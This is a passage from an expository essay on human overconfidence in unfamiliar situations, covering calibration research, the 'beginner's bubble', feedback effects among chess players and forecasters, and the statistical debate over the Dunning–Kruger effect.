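| Luck in accuracy | 5.8 points |
| Both | 8.0 points |

After both corrections, confidence falls most of the way it should. The remaining shortfall of 2 points is not statistically significant, but with a margin of error of 2.7 points, the true shortfall could be zero or nearly 5 points. Juslin and colleagues also warn that errors may build up when corrections are combined.

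The criticism applies to some of the earlier results more than others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff set the difficulty of their 500 questions in advance, which removes the problem with luck, and told the people choosing the questions to avoid deceptive ones. They did not correct for the limits of the scale, so 0.37 is probably too low. Slips in using a scale can't explain the doctors' confidence on the harder cases, because even doctors who marked the scale at random would have averaged 5, not 6.4. The selection of cases might explain more of it. A case can be hard because the symptoms point to the wrong disease, and the study provides little evidence of how often doctors meet such cases in practice.

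Selection is more than an artifact here, though, because people's usual rules of thumb may fail as often in an unfamiliar place as they do on a quiz full of surprising facts. People averaged 73% confidence on both random and selected questions, even though they did worse on the selected ones. These averages come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people don't notice when their usual ways of finding an answer have become less reliable.

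### Why people overlook what they don't know

People may be overconfident partly because they judge an answer by the evidence they have and forget the evidence they lack. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues call this "neglect of unknowns" in *Known Unknowns*. They tested whether prompting people to think about the missing evidence makes them better calibrated.

In one experiment, 254 people answered questions with four options. Some first had to list two things they didn't know that would help them choose. For example, someone comparing the engines of four cars might write that she doesn't know what one of the models is. The people who listed unknowns were 56.8% confident on average, compared with 61.1% for those who received no prompt. They were overconfident by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 23.5 for the other group. Part of that gap comes from their slightly higher accuracy, though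 the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

A further experiment used randomly drawn questions, which answers one of Juslin's objections. People answered ten questions normally, then ten more with a prompt to list either unknowns or reasons why another answer might be right. Among those who listed unknowns, confidence fell from 67.8% to 62.8% while accuracy stayed at about 62%, so overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Among those who listed reasons, overconfidence fell from 4.5 points to 3.4. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

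Listing unknowns seems to reduce confidence mainly where people are overconfident, rather than on every topic. It cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where people were usually overconfident, such as the calories in foods, and made almost no difference on the others. This contrast was only marginally significant (p = 0.063), but if it is real, people had useful information about their own ignorance that they weren't using.

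The method should help least in unfamiliar situations, where people know least, although Walters and colleagues did not test this prediction. They give the example of estimating whether Iraq had nuclear weapons before the 2003 war. An analyst might know that such weapons need enriched uranium but forget to ask whether Iraq had any. A prompt to list missing information could remind her, but it wouldn't help someone who had never heard of enriched uranium, because he couldn't list it as missing.

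Familiar wording can also keep people from noticing that they don't know an answer. People often judge whether they know something before they have found the answer, partly by how familiar the question looks. In a 1992 experiment by Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter, people decided very quickly whether to recall the answer to an arithmetic problem or work it out. Those who had often seen the same numbers tended to choose recall, even when the operation was different and they had never seen the answer. Something similar may happen when people are asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, many people confuse absinthe with amethyst.

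If people use familiarity in this way, they should doubt themselves when a situation looks strange, but may not when a new situation looks normal. A British visitor to the United States will probably ask what an unfamiliar word means. But if someone tells her there is ice on the pavement, she may not realize that "pavement" usually means the road in America.

People also overestimate how well they can explain things, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. They seem to have mistaken years of using the devices and being able to recognize the parts for knowing how the parts work together. The illusion was weaker for plain facts, such as the capitals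 of countries, perhaps because people can easily check whether a name comes to mind. Someone who relies on a shallow explanation may do well until conditions change and she has to predict what will happen.

### Where difficulty and novelty differ

Most of this evidence is about hard questions rather than unfamiliar ones. It is still relevant because unfamiliar questions tend to be hard, and because people have to judge how much they know in both cases.

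Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a test that separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. Graduate students in psychology answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% of each set right and were equally well calibrated on both. So their expertise helped them answer questions in their field, but didn't make them better at recognizing when they were wrong. This suggests that unfamiliarity affects calibration mainly by making questions harder, though general knowledge isn't very unfamiliar to graduate students.

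Other evidence is more favorable to people. In 1993, Juslin reported that people were well calibrated both on easy questions and on questions that were harder only because their content was less familiar. Their usual ways of finding an answer were equally reliable on both. On this view, unfamiliar material causes overconfidence only when it makes people's usual methods misleading.

Questions about the future are even more novel, since nobody knows the answers yet. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a research project by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and others, describes three experiments in which people predicted events in the following month, such as elections and sports results. Their confidence followed almost the same pattern as on equally difficult questions about past facts, although a slightly larger share of people never claimed to be certain.

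People have even been well calibrated about an event with no close precedent. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. No sitting American president had visited the People's Republic before, and the students were not experts in foreign affairs. Lichtenstein and colleagues still found their calibration remarkably good except at the extremes. This could be partly luck, because there were only 15 outcomes and all were connected to the same trips.

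These tests also supply the possible answers, which people often lack in a new situation. A driver who sees an unknown object in the road has to think of what it might be, and she may not think of the right thing. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein compared questions that mentioned only one possible answer with versions that added a second. Perceptronics reports that people were less overconfident and better calibrated when they saw both. People who have to think of the possibilities themselves may therefore be more overconfident than the quiz results suggest.

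## Are beginners less sure of themselves than experienced people?

A quiz measures confidence at a single moment, so researchers who want to know whether doubt lasts as people get used to a new task have to follow them from their first attempt. Sanchez and Dunning (2018) did this in four experiments in *Overconfidence among beginners*. In the best-known version, people learned to diagnose "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The diseases were invented, so nobody had any experience of them.

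### The beginner's bubble

Participants diagnosed 60 cases one at a time, according to Peter Park's *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*. After each diagnosis, they stated the probability that it was right and then immediately learned the answer. The symptoms were useful but imperfect clues, so even someone who had mastered the task would have made mistakes.

At the start, people were slightly underconfident, getting 55% of the diagnoses right with an average confidence of 50%. After a few more successes their confidence reached 73%, though they were still right less than 60% of the time. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge in confidence the "beginner's bubble". These figures come from Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, which summarizes an article by the two researchers.

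Confidence then leveled off as accuracy slowly improved, and later began to rise again. An op-ed that Dunning co-wrote, excerpted in HotAir's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), describes confidence settling closer to people's real ability during this stage. Park, a mathematician who was not involved in the experiments, writes that confidence fell in the middle and that the gap between confidence and accuracy was growing by the end. Both accounts could be right if the gap narrowed while confidence was level and widened again afterward, but that would mean people were still not well calibrated after 60 rounds of immediate feedback.

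Park adds that the curve looked almost the same in every version of the experiment, including one in which people were paid for accuracy, even though people did better in some versions than in others. So their confidence seems to have depended more on how many cases they had seen than on how well they had done.

These results support part of the common view about novelty. Complete beginners were about as cautious as they should have been, but they lost that caution after a little experience, long before they were good at the task. If drivers are similar, someone new to driving on the left may be at greater risk on the third day than on the first.

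Sanchez and Dunning did not compare people's confidence on the new task with the same people's confidence on a familiar one, so the experiments don't show that confidence fell when people met the new task.

### Theories built on a few cases

Sanchez and Dunning think the bubble comes from theories that people form too eagerly after only a few cases. Someone who sees two sick patients with a rash may decide that a rash identifies the disease. She now has a rule to apply, so she feels she understands the task. When later cases contradict the rule, she has to revise it, which would explain the pause.

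A calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose half of the patients are sick, and there are eight symptoms that have nothing to do with the disease, each of which half of the patients have. After four cases, the chance that a particular symptom has matched the diagnosis perfectly is 1 in 8, counting both the symptoms that seem to indicate illness and those that seem to indicate health. The chance that at least one of the eight has done so is

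1 − (7/8)⁸ = 66%.

After four patients, a beginner who looks for a pattern will probably find a worthless one that fits every case. After 20 patients, the chance of this is only about 1 in 65,000. A careful learner would therefore put little trust in any rule based on four cases.

Good luck alone can't explain the bubble. Some beginners get their first few cases right by chance and should become more confident, while others get them wrong and should become less confident. If everyone responded sensibly, these changes would roughly cancel out, and average confidence would stay close to average accuracy. For average confidence to reach 73%, people must have learned more from their successes than from their failures, or trusted their theories too much.

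Early success does seem to matter, though. According to a summary on the medical education site Omnicuris, Cate and colleagues (2026) had people guess the meanings of kanji, the characters used in Japanese writing. Some kanji are easier to guess because they look like what they mean. Everyone saw the same mixture, but some started with the easy ones and others with the hard ones. Those who started with the easy ones remembered doing better and expected to do better in future.

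### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Sanchez and Dunning looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in two studies of financial literacy. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply in young adulthood, then leveled off until late adulthood, when they rose again. Actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout. These studies compare people of different ages rather than following the same people through life, so some of the differences may be between generations. There is also no correct value to compare the self-ratings with, so they can't show at what age people became overconfident.

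Truck drivers show a similar pattern. Park describes research by Hoffman and Burks in which drivers estimated how many miles they would cover each week. Their average estimate first rose with experience and then fell, while the miles they actually drove kept increasing.

Sanchez and Dunning later repeated two of their experiments and got the same curve. The closest test by other researchers had more mixed results. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 students to diagnose real illnesses, such as measles and meningitis, by choosing from four options. One group received no training, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. Each case had three stages, each of which added symptoms. The table gives the lowest and highest average overconfidence across the stages, in percentage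 points.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 12 to 23 | 16 to 22 |
| Five minutes with the sheet | 26 to 37 | 28 to 33 |
| Sheet available throughout | 3 to 8 | 12 to 13 |

Studying briefly made people more overconfident, as Sanchez and Dunning would predict. In the first experiment, more than half of the extra overconfidence came from lower accuracy, as students who had studied briefly scored 9 points lower than those who had not studied. In the second, accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, so the extra overconfidence came mainly from higher confidence. The briefly trained students also asked for more symptoms less often, doing so 42% of the time after the first stage, compared with 60% for each of the other groups.

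The same students took part in both experiments, so the second isn't an independent replication. Hong and colleagues also registered their hypotheses only after analyzing the data. The third group had a sheet to consult, which isn't the same as having experience, so its results are weak evidence of what happens later in learning.

The untrained students matter most here because they were already overconfident. But they weren't complete beginners. Almost everyone has had a fever and heard of measles, so the students had something to base a theory on before they saw the first patient, which nobody has for an invented zombie disease.

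Most unfamiliar questions resemble something people know, which may limit how often beginners are cautious in practice. In a talk published as Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning gives the example of asking Americans which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. They are about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% get it right. Most say summer, presumably because summer is hot, but the answer is winter.

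Other studies have found that beginners are overconfident from the start. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, people made 20 rounds of guesses about coins and weights. Their confidence fell from 60.2% to 52.8% over the rounds, while they were right 50.3% of the time overall. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* reports that many ordinary people had some confidence that they could land a plane in an emergency, and that their confidence rose after they watched a three-minute video of a pilot landing one.

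In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (2017), Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel used a double-or-quits game that got harder as it went on. They found that people became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability. So confidence often grows too quickly during learning, but it is less certain that beginners start out unsure of themselves. They seem most likely to do so when they can tell that they know nothing relevant.

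### Knowing something and claiming more

Surveys of scientific knowledge also suggest that overconfidence is greatest among people who know a moderate amount. Lackner and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence*, analyzed four large surveys spanning 30 years. They measured how often people gave a wrong answer when they could have said "I don't know", rather than asking people how sure they were. This tendency peaked at intermediate levels of knowledge. One of the researchers told Nautilus, in *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, that the gap between confidence and knowledge does not appear at the lowest levels.

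Guessing could produce some of this peak. Suppose two people know nothing about science and face 12 true-or-false questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. One says "I don't know" every time and scores zero. The other guesses every time and gets about six right and six wrong. The guesser appears to have intermediate knowledge and to be overconfident, although she knows no more than the other person and may be well aware that she is guessing. Her guessing is also reasonable if wrong answers aren't penalized. According to a press release from LIP, a Portuguese physics laboratory where some of the researchers work, the measure might not generalize to surveys that penalize wrong answers heavily, and the study can't establish cause and effect.

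Claims to know things that don't exist are harder to explain away. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of them invented. Those who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject. For example, people who thought they knew a lot about biology tended to claim knowledge of invented biological terms in particular.

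A further experiment tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes these claims. According to Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think*, people took an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. The easy quiz made people rate their knowledge of geography more highly, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist. Feeling more knowledgeable was enough to make unfamiliar names seem familiar.

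Education can have this effect too. In his talk, Dunning describes asking students about legal and psychological concepts that his team had invented. After a course on psychology and law, 83% claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class. Traces of the effect remained two years later. This is partly understandable, since a student who has just finished a course may assume that a plausible term came up in a lecture she has half forgotten. But she has also become worse at noticing when something is new to her.

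Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts were less likely to make false claims, while people who only saw themselves as experts were more likely to. This separates two effects of experience that usually occur together. People gain knowledge, which helps them notice what they don't know, but they also come to think more highly of themselves, which makes them less likely to look for gaps in their knowledge.

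### When feedback helps

If overconfidence came only from a lack of information about one's ability, tournament chess players should have very little. Each has a public rating that goes up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. The most common system, Elo, also turns ratings into predictions. Someone rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

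points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players thought their true ability was 89 points above their rating. Under the rating formula, a player 89 points better than an opponent would score about 0.625 points per game, compared with 0.5 for equal players. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

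Some of the overconfident players could have been right, since ratings lag behind players who are improving quickly. But a year later, only 11.3% of them had reached the rating they had claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, while the top-rated players were accurate. Researchers dispute whether weak performers are generally unable to see their own errors, but either way, the average player still overestimated their ability despite long experience and excellent feedback.

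In *Unskilled and optimistic*, club bridge players also kept predicting that they would do better than they did, even though they knew how they ranked against one another and got their results after every session.

Some groups learn to be well calibrated. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) write that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. They cite Murphy and Winkler's study of weather forecasters and Keren's study of bridge players. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year she can check the probabilities she gave against a long record.

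That is probably why forecasters do better than chess players. A chess player's results show her how well she plays, but nobody grades her opinion of her own ability, and she can explain a bad tournament by saying she was tired. A forecaster's job is to produce probabilities, and a record of them leaves less room for excuses. The bridge players in the two studies may differ for the same reason. Players routinely judge whether a particular hand will succeed, but they don't routinely predict their score for the evening.

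In most professions, feedback is slower or less clear. A doctor may never learn that a patient she sent home went to another hospital, and an investor can make money on a bad decision. Even regular feedback may not be enough to correct overconfidence. *Learning to be overprecise* (Merkle and Schreiber, 2024) examined more than 40,000 forecasts that financial professionals made over 20 years, each with a range that was supposed to contain the outcome. When an outcome fell outside the range, the forecasters widened their next ranges, and when it fell inside, they narrowed them. These adjustments were sensible but too small, and the group's ranges remained too narrow for the whole period.

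Knowing more doesn't by itself make people less overprecise, because experts also give narrower ranges. Suppose a novice's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, and she gives a range of 10 on either side of each estimate. An expert's errors have a standard deviation of 5, and he gives a range of 5 on either side. If the errors follow a bell curve, both people's ranges contain the truth 68% of the time. If both claim to be 90% sure, they are equally overprecise, even though his errors are typically half as large. Prims and Moore note that experts and novices often show similar overprecision.

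### Does good calibration carry over to a new field?

People who have learned to doubt themselves the right amount in one field might do the same in another. The best test would be to ask well-calibrated weather forecasters for probabilities on a subject new to them, before they get any feedback on it. The available evidence is less direct.

The eight overconfidence researchers who took Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than untrained people did, so some of their knowledge may have carried over. But they overcorrected, perhaps because they knew that people should be less sure without knowing how much less sure to be on this test.

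Experts may also not know the limits of their knowledge, even within their own field. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident on average, mainly because they were right more often and surer of their right answers. But they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the non-experts were in theirs. If an expert's usual methods stop working in a new situation, she may therefore be no quicker than a beginner to suspect it.

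## What does the Dunning–Kruger debate show?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do badly on a test overestimate their performance much more than people who do well. People often cite it as proof that the ignorant can't tell how ignorant they are. If that were true, people in new situations, where most know little, would have trouble recognizing how little they know. Researchers broadly agree that the pattern exists, but they have argued for more than 20 years about what causes it.

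### The original experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell University students on humor, logic and grammar. In the humor test, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other tests, which had right answers, consisted of 20 logic questions, 20 grammar questions and ten puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Students then estimated their percentile rank among their peers, from 0 (the bottom) to 99 (the top).

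The table gives average percentiles for the quarter of students who did worst on each test and the quarter who did best.

| | Worst quarter: actual | Worst quarter: estimated | Best quarter: actual | Best quarter: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (45 students) | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar (84 students) | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles (140 students) | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

On the humor test, the worst quarter scored in the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves in the 58th. Weak students also overestimated their raw scores. The worst quarter on the card puzzles thought they had solved an average of 5.5 out of ten, when they had solved 0.3.

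A popular graph of the effect shows confidence peaking among people who know very little, dropping sharply as they learn more, and then slowly recovering. Kruger and Dunning's paper contains no such curve. In every row of the table, the best students rated themselves higher than the worst students did, and on the humor test self-ratings also tended to rise with ability. The graph looks more like the beginner's bubble, which Sanchez and Dunning described almost 20 years later.

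Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that the skill needed to do a task is often the skill needed to judge the result. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and won't notice them, because she would need those rules to find them. Later researchers call this the dual-burden account.

In a follow-up experiment, Kruger and Dunning invited back the students who had scored best and worst on a grammar test and asked them to mark five other students' tests. The worst students' marks had a correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the best students' marks. The best students then raised their estimates of their own rank, which had been too low because they assumed that others had found the test as easy as they did. The worst students did not lower theirs, even though they had just seen better work.

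The other experiment used the card puzzles. A typical puzzle shows the cards A, 7, B and 4, and the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The right answer is to turn over A and 4, but people are often tempted to turn over the 7. After the test, half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own answers. In the lowest-scoring quarter, the trained students cut their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

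So people who lack a skill can overlook mistakes they would notice if they had it. But the training worked much like an answer key, which would help anyone who had gotten the puzzles wrong. The experiment doesn't show that weak students judge themselves less accurately than strong students would on puzzles that were just as hard for them.

### Regression to the mean

Test scores depend partly on luck, such as which questions come up. People with very low scores have usually been unlucky as well as unskilled. On a second test they would probably do better, and people with very high scores would probably do worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

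Its size depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. Suppose the reliability is 0.6 and the average score is 50. The expected true level of someone who scores *x* is then

50 + 0.6 × (*x* − 50).

Someone who scores 20 has an expected true level of 32, and someone who scores 80 has an expected true level of 68. If both know their true levels exactly and give them as their estimates, the low scorer will seem to overestimate herself by 12 points and the high scorer will seem to underestimate himself by 12, even though neither has misjudged their ability.

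Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression alone should produce errors of the same size at both ends, whereas the worst quarter of students in their experiments were off by nearly four times as much as the best quarter. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, answered that people also tend to think they are better than average. Suppose everyone in the example adds 10 points to their estimate. The person who scored 20 now says 42 and seems to overestimate by 22, while the person who scored 80 says 78 and seems to underestimate by only 2. The weaker person therefore seems much less accurate, even though both overrate their ability by the same 10 points.

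In Krueger and Mueller's replication, the lowest and highest scorers made equally large errors once the researchers removed either regression to the mean or the general tendency to feel above average. They also found no evidence that differences in insight explained the errors.

Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* points out that regression produces the pattern even when a test measures skill perfectly, as long as people's estimates of their skill are only loosely related to their actual skill. It describes a 2002 simulation in which Ackerman and colleagues generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19 and labeled one number in each pair "knowledge" and the other "self-report". The quarter of pairs with the lowest knowledge scores averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-report.

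In that simulation, people at the bottom do rate themselves too highly, but they have no less insight than anyone else. Everyone's guesses are equally vague, and a vague guess tends to land near the middle, which is too high for someone at the bottom.

The limits of the scale add to this, because a student who deserves 3 out of 100 can't guess much lower. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that these limits alone explain the pattern in exam predictions by 665 students in Moscow. Their model matches the predictions closely, but only when its random errors have a standard deviation of about 30 points. Their initial estimate from the same data was about 13. With errors of about 13 points, the limits would matter mainly to students near 0 or 100, so the limits probably explain only part of the pattern.

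### Taking luck out of the scores

One way to remove the luck is to sort people by skill with one test and measure their overestimation with another, because someone who was unlucky on the first test is no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky on the second. Krueger and Mueller did this and the effect disappeared. However, Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, note that scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.56 for an easy test and 0.17 for a hard one. Such unreliable tests barely separate skilled people from unskilled ones, so they could hide a real effect.

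Feld and colleagues set out the problem algebraically. A score is skill plus luck. Overestimation is the person's estimate minus her score, so the same luck enters it with the opposite sign. Let *β* be the true change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill, and *R* the reliability of the test. If researchers simply compare overestimation with scores, their estimate of *β* will be off by

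−(1 + *β*)(1 − *R*).

If skill and overconfidence are unrelated, *β* is zero. With a reliability of 0.6, researchers would still find that overestimation falls by 0.4 points for each extra point scored, or 12 points for every 30, as in the example above.

Dunning, Kruger and others tried to correct for unreliability in a 2008 paper led by Joyce Ehrlinger, and concluded that the effect survived. But they divided the estimate by the reliability. In the example, that turns −0.4 into −0.67, which is further from the true value of zero, so their result is weak evidence for the effect. Feld and colleagues make the same criticism.

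Their own study is better evidence. They asked 75 economics students to predict their exam grades four weeks in advance, and offered a chance to win a voucher for an accurate prediction. They used first-year grades as the separate measure of skill. This made the effect significantly smaller, but weaker students still overrated themselves more than stronger ones.

Dunning (2022) cites this study in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* to show that the effect is more than an artifact. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) reply in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that a separate measure of skill removes only one kind of regression, and that students' predictions would still be only loosely related to their ability, which is enough to produce the pattern. McIntosh and Della Sala are right that the remaining effect doesn't establish the dual-burden account, because that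 account also requires weak performers to be worse judges of themselves.

### Are weak performers worse judges of themselves?

If less able people have less insight into their ability, their guesses about it should be more scattered, as well as too high on average. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for this by comparing measured intelligence with self-rated intelligence in a sample of the general public. According to Hiller's *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), they found errors of equal size across the whole range of intelligence.

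Hiller thinks this result probably depends on how people's ratings were converted into IQ points. The conversion treated each step on the rating scale as worth the same number of points. But few people have very high or very low IQs, so if the steps represent ranks, those near the ends should be worth more. Hiller suggests that a conversion based on the normal curve would have been more suitable.

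*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) applied Gignac and Zajenkowski's methods to a nationally representative group of British children and did find the effect. It combined 18 tests that the children took at ages 5, 10 and 16, so luck affected the scores much less than it would on a single quiz. Males tended to overrate themselves and females to underrate themselves, but the effect did not differ by gender. However, the children rated how clever they were and how well they did at school, and a child who overrates her cleverness can still know when she is stuck on a problem.

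Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, compared the two explanations with a mathematical model. In the model, a person begins with beliefs about her ability and the difficulty of the test. After each question, she forms an impression of whether she got it right, and this impression is wrong with probability *ε*. If her chance of answering correctly is *p*, the chance that she thinks she was right is

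(1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*(1 − *p*).

With an *ε* of 0.5, her impressions would be no better than coin tosses. She combines them with her initial beliefs by Bayes' rule, much as in Moore and Healy's model. Her estimate falls between the two, so weak performers overestimate themselves even if everyone has the same *ε*. In a second version of the model, *ε* is higher for people with lower scores, as the dual-burden account requires.

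The two versions make similar predictions except for very high and very low scores, so Jansen and colleagues needed a large sample to distinguish between them. They gave Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic questions to people online, with about 4,000 taking each test. After exclusions, 3,515 people remained for grammar and 3,543 for logic. On both tests, the version in which weak performers have a higher *ε* fitted the data significantly better.

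The difference in insight is small, though Dunning takes it as support for his account. In the best-fitting model for grammar, someone who gets 20% of the questions right misjudges 43% of her answers, and someone who gets 80% right misjudges 37%. Allowing *ε* to vary reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. McIntosh and Della Sala add that the models with fixed and varying *ε* look the same when people are grouped into quarters, as in Kruger and Dunning's graphs. *ε* is also inferred from people's estimates of their total score, not from what they thought of each answer.

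In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested 151 students and graduates on puzzles that involved choosing the shape that completes a pattern. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"), and at the end they estimated their overall performance. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

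The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared in the overall estimates. The correlation between skill and overestimation of one's rank was −0.57. But the ratings of individual answers did not fit the dual-burden account:

- Weak performers were less confident than strong ones, even after McIntosh and colleagues allowed for how many answers each person got right.
- Weak performers' ratings did a worse job of separating right answers from wrong ones. But this was because they had less information about the puzzles, not because they used it less well. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures how much of the available information reaches a person's confidence ratings, had no clear relationship with skill.
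- Differences in insight did not produce the pattern in the overall estimates, and if anything worked slightly against it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that weak performers have a general defect in self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that they were as unsure as they should have been. The weakest performers did barely better than guessing, yet their average confidence rating was 2.3, near the middle of the 1-to-4 scale. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate because the best performers gave similar ratings to their wrong answers. But the best performers might have been too sure of those answers as well, and we can't tell which rating corresponds to a 50% chance.

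Dunning also cites a case from medical training. Of 95 students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the assessment, but only three of them realized it. This could have happened even if weak students had no less insight than strong ones, because if all 95 had assumed they passed, the 59 who did pass would have been right by default. More revealingly, 19 of the 36 still didn't recognize their failure after watching a video of themselves, presumably because they didn't know what a correct resuscitation looks like.

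### Are the most able people the most overconfident?

Dawson and de Meza (2026) go further than the other critics in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*. They reanalyzed data from thousands of people in large replication studies, using a method that allows for randomness in both the scores and people's predictions of them. According to a statement from the University of Bath, where Dawson works, people at all levels of ability tend to be overconfident, and the most able are the most overconfident.

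Correcting for luck could reverse the effect instead of just shrinking it. Suppose the average score is again 50, someone who scores 20 estimates her level at 35, and someone who scores 80 estimates his at 77.

| | Scores 20, estimates 35 | Scores 80, estimates 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 15 too high | 3 too low |
| Error if reliability is 0.6 (true levels 32 and 68) | 3 too high | 9 too high |
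| Error if reliability is 0.9 (true levels 23 and 77) | 12 too high | None |

The raw figures look like a typical Dunning–Kruger result. But the stronger person is more overconfident if the test has a reliability of 0.6, and the weaker person is if it has a reliability of 0.9. The answer depends heavily on how much of each score is due to luck, so it could differ from test to test. That may be why Dawson and de Meza's result conflicts with that of Feld and colleagues, who also corrected for luck and still found weaker students more overconfident. Dawson and de Meza have far more data, but their result is new, and it would be more convincing if other researchers reproduced it on tests with well-measured reliability.

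Dawson and de Meza suggest that overconfidence evolved to signal ability. Able people make fewer serious mistakes when they trust themselves too much, so overconfidence harms them less, and others can take their confidence as a sign of skill. The reversal doesn't depend on this theory, since able people could overrate themselves for other reasons.

All these corrections are about ability, but people can also be wrong about a particular result. Someone who scored 20 and believes she scored 35 is mistaken about that test, even if she was unlucky. Dunning makes a similar point about more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynecology rotation. Those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average. If they used that expectation to decide how much to study, they studied too little, whatever caused the error.

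### Wrong rules that feel right

Both sides agree that mistaking a wrong rule for the right one is one cause of real overconfidence. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The correct total is £265, but some people add £5 a year and get £200. They are quite confident because they have a method and it gives a definite answer. People without a method are more likely to realize that they don't know. In a 2013 study, Dunning and two colleagues found that the Dunning–Kruger effect was strongest when people had systematic misconceptions like this. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that such cases have a psychological cause.

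Misconceptions may also explain why the errors on the card puzzles were so large. Students who solved almost none of them, yet thought they had solved more than half, were probably not just guessing. They may have been choosing the cards the rule mentions, which gives an answer every time and never feels like a guess. The pattern puzzles that McIntosh and colleagues used are less likely to suggest a false rule, so their results may not apply to tasks that do suggest one.

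Kruger and Dunning's paper opens with the extreme case of McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two banks in Pittsburgh in 1995 without a disguise and was baffled when the police showed him the surveillance tapes. He had rubbed lemon juice on his face, apparently believing it would make him invisible to cameras. He would probably have worn a mask if he had had no theory about cameras.

### Unskilled is not the same as new

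The Dunning–Kruger studies compare people of different skill on the same task. They don't show how one person's confidence changes when she moves from a familiar task to a new one. The tasks also weren't new to the people who did them badly. Kruger and Dunning found it striking that students misjudged their own ability in subjects as familiar as grammar and logic.

This difference matters because newcomers often know that they are new. A lawyer who takes up beekeeping may be as bad at it as the worst grammar student is at grammar, but she knows she has never opened a hive. The student has written English for years and may have no such warning. So even if the dual-burden account were entirely correct, the lawyer might still be appropriately unsure of her beekeeping.

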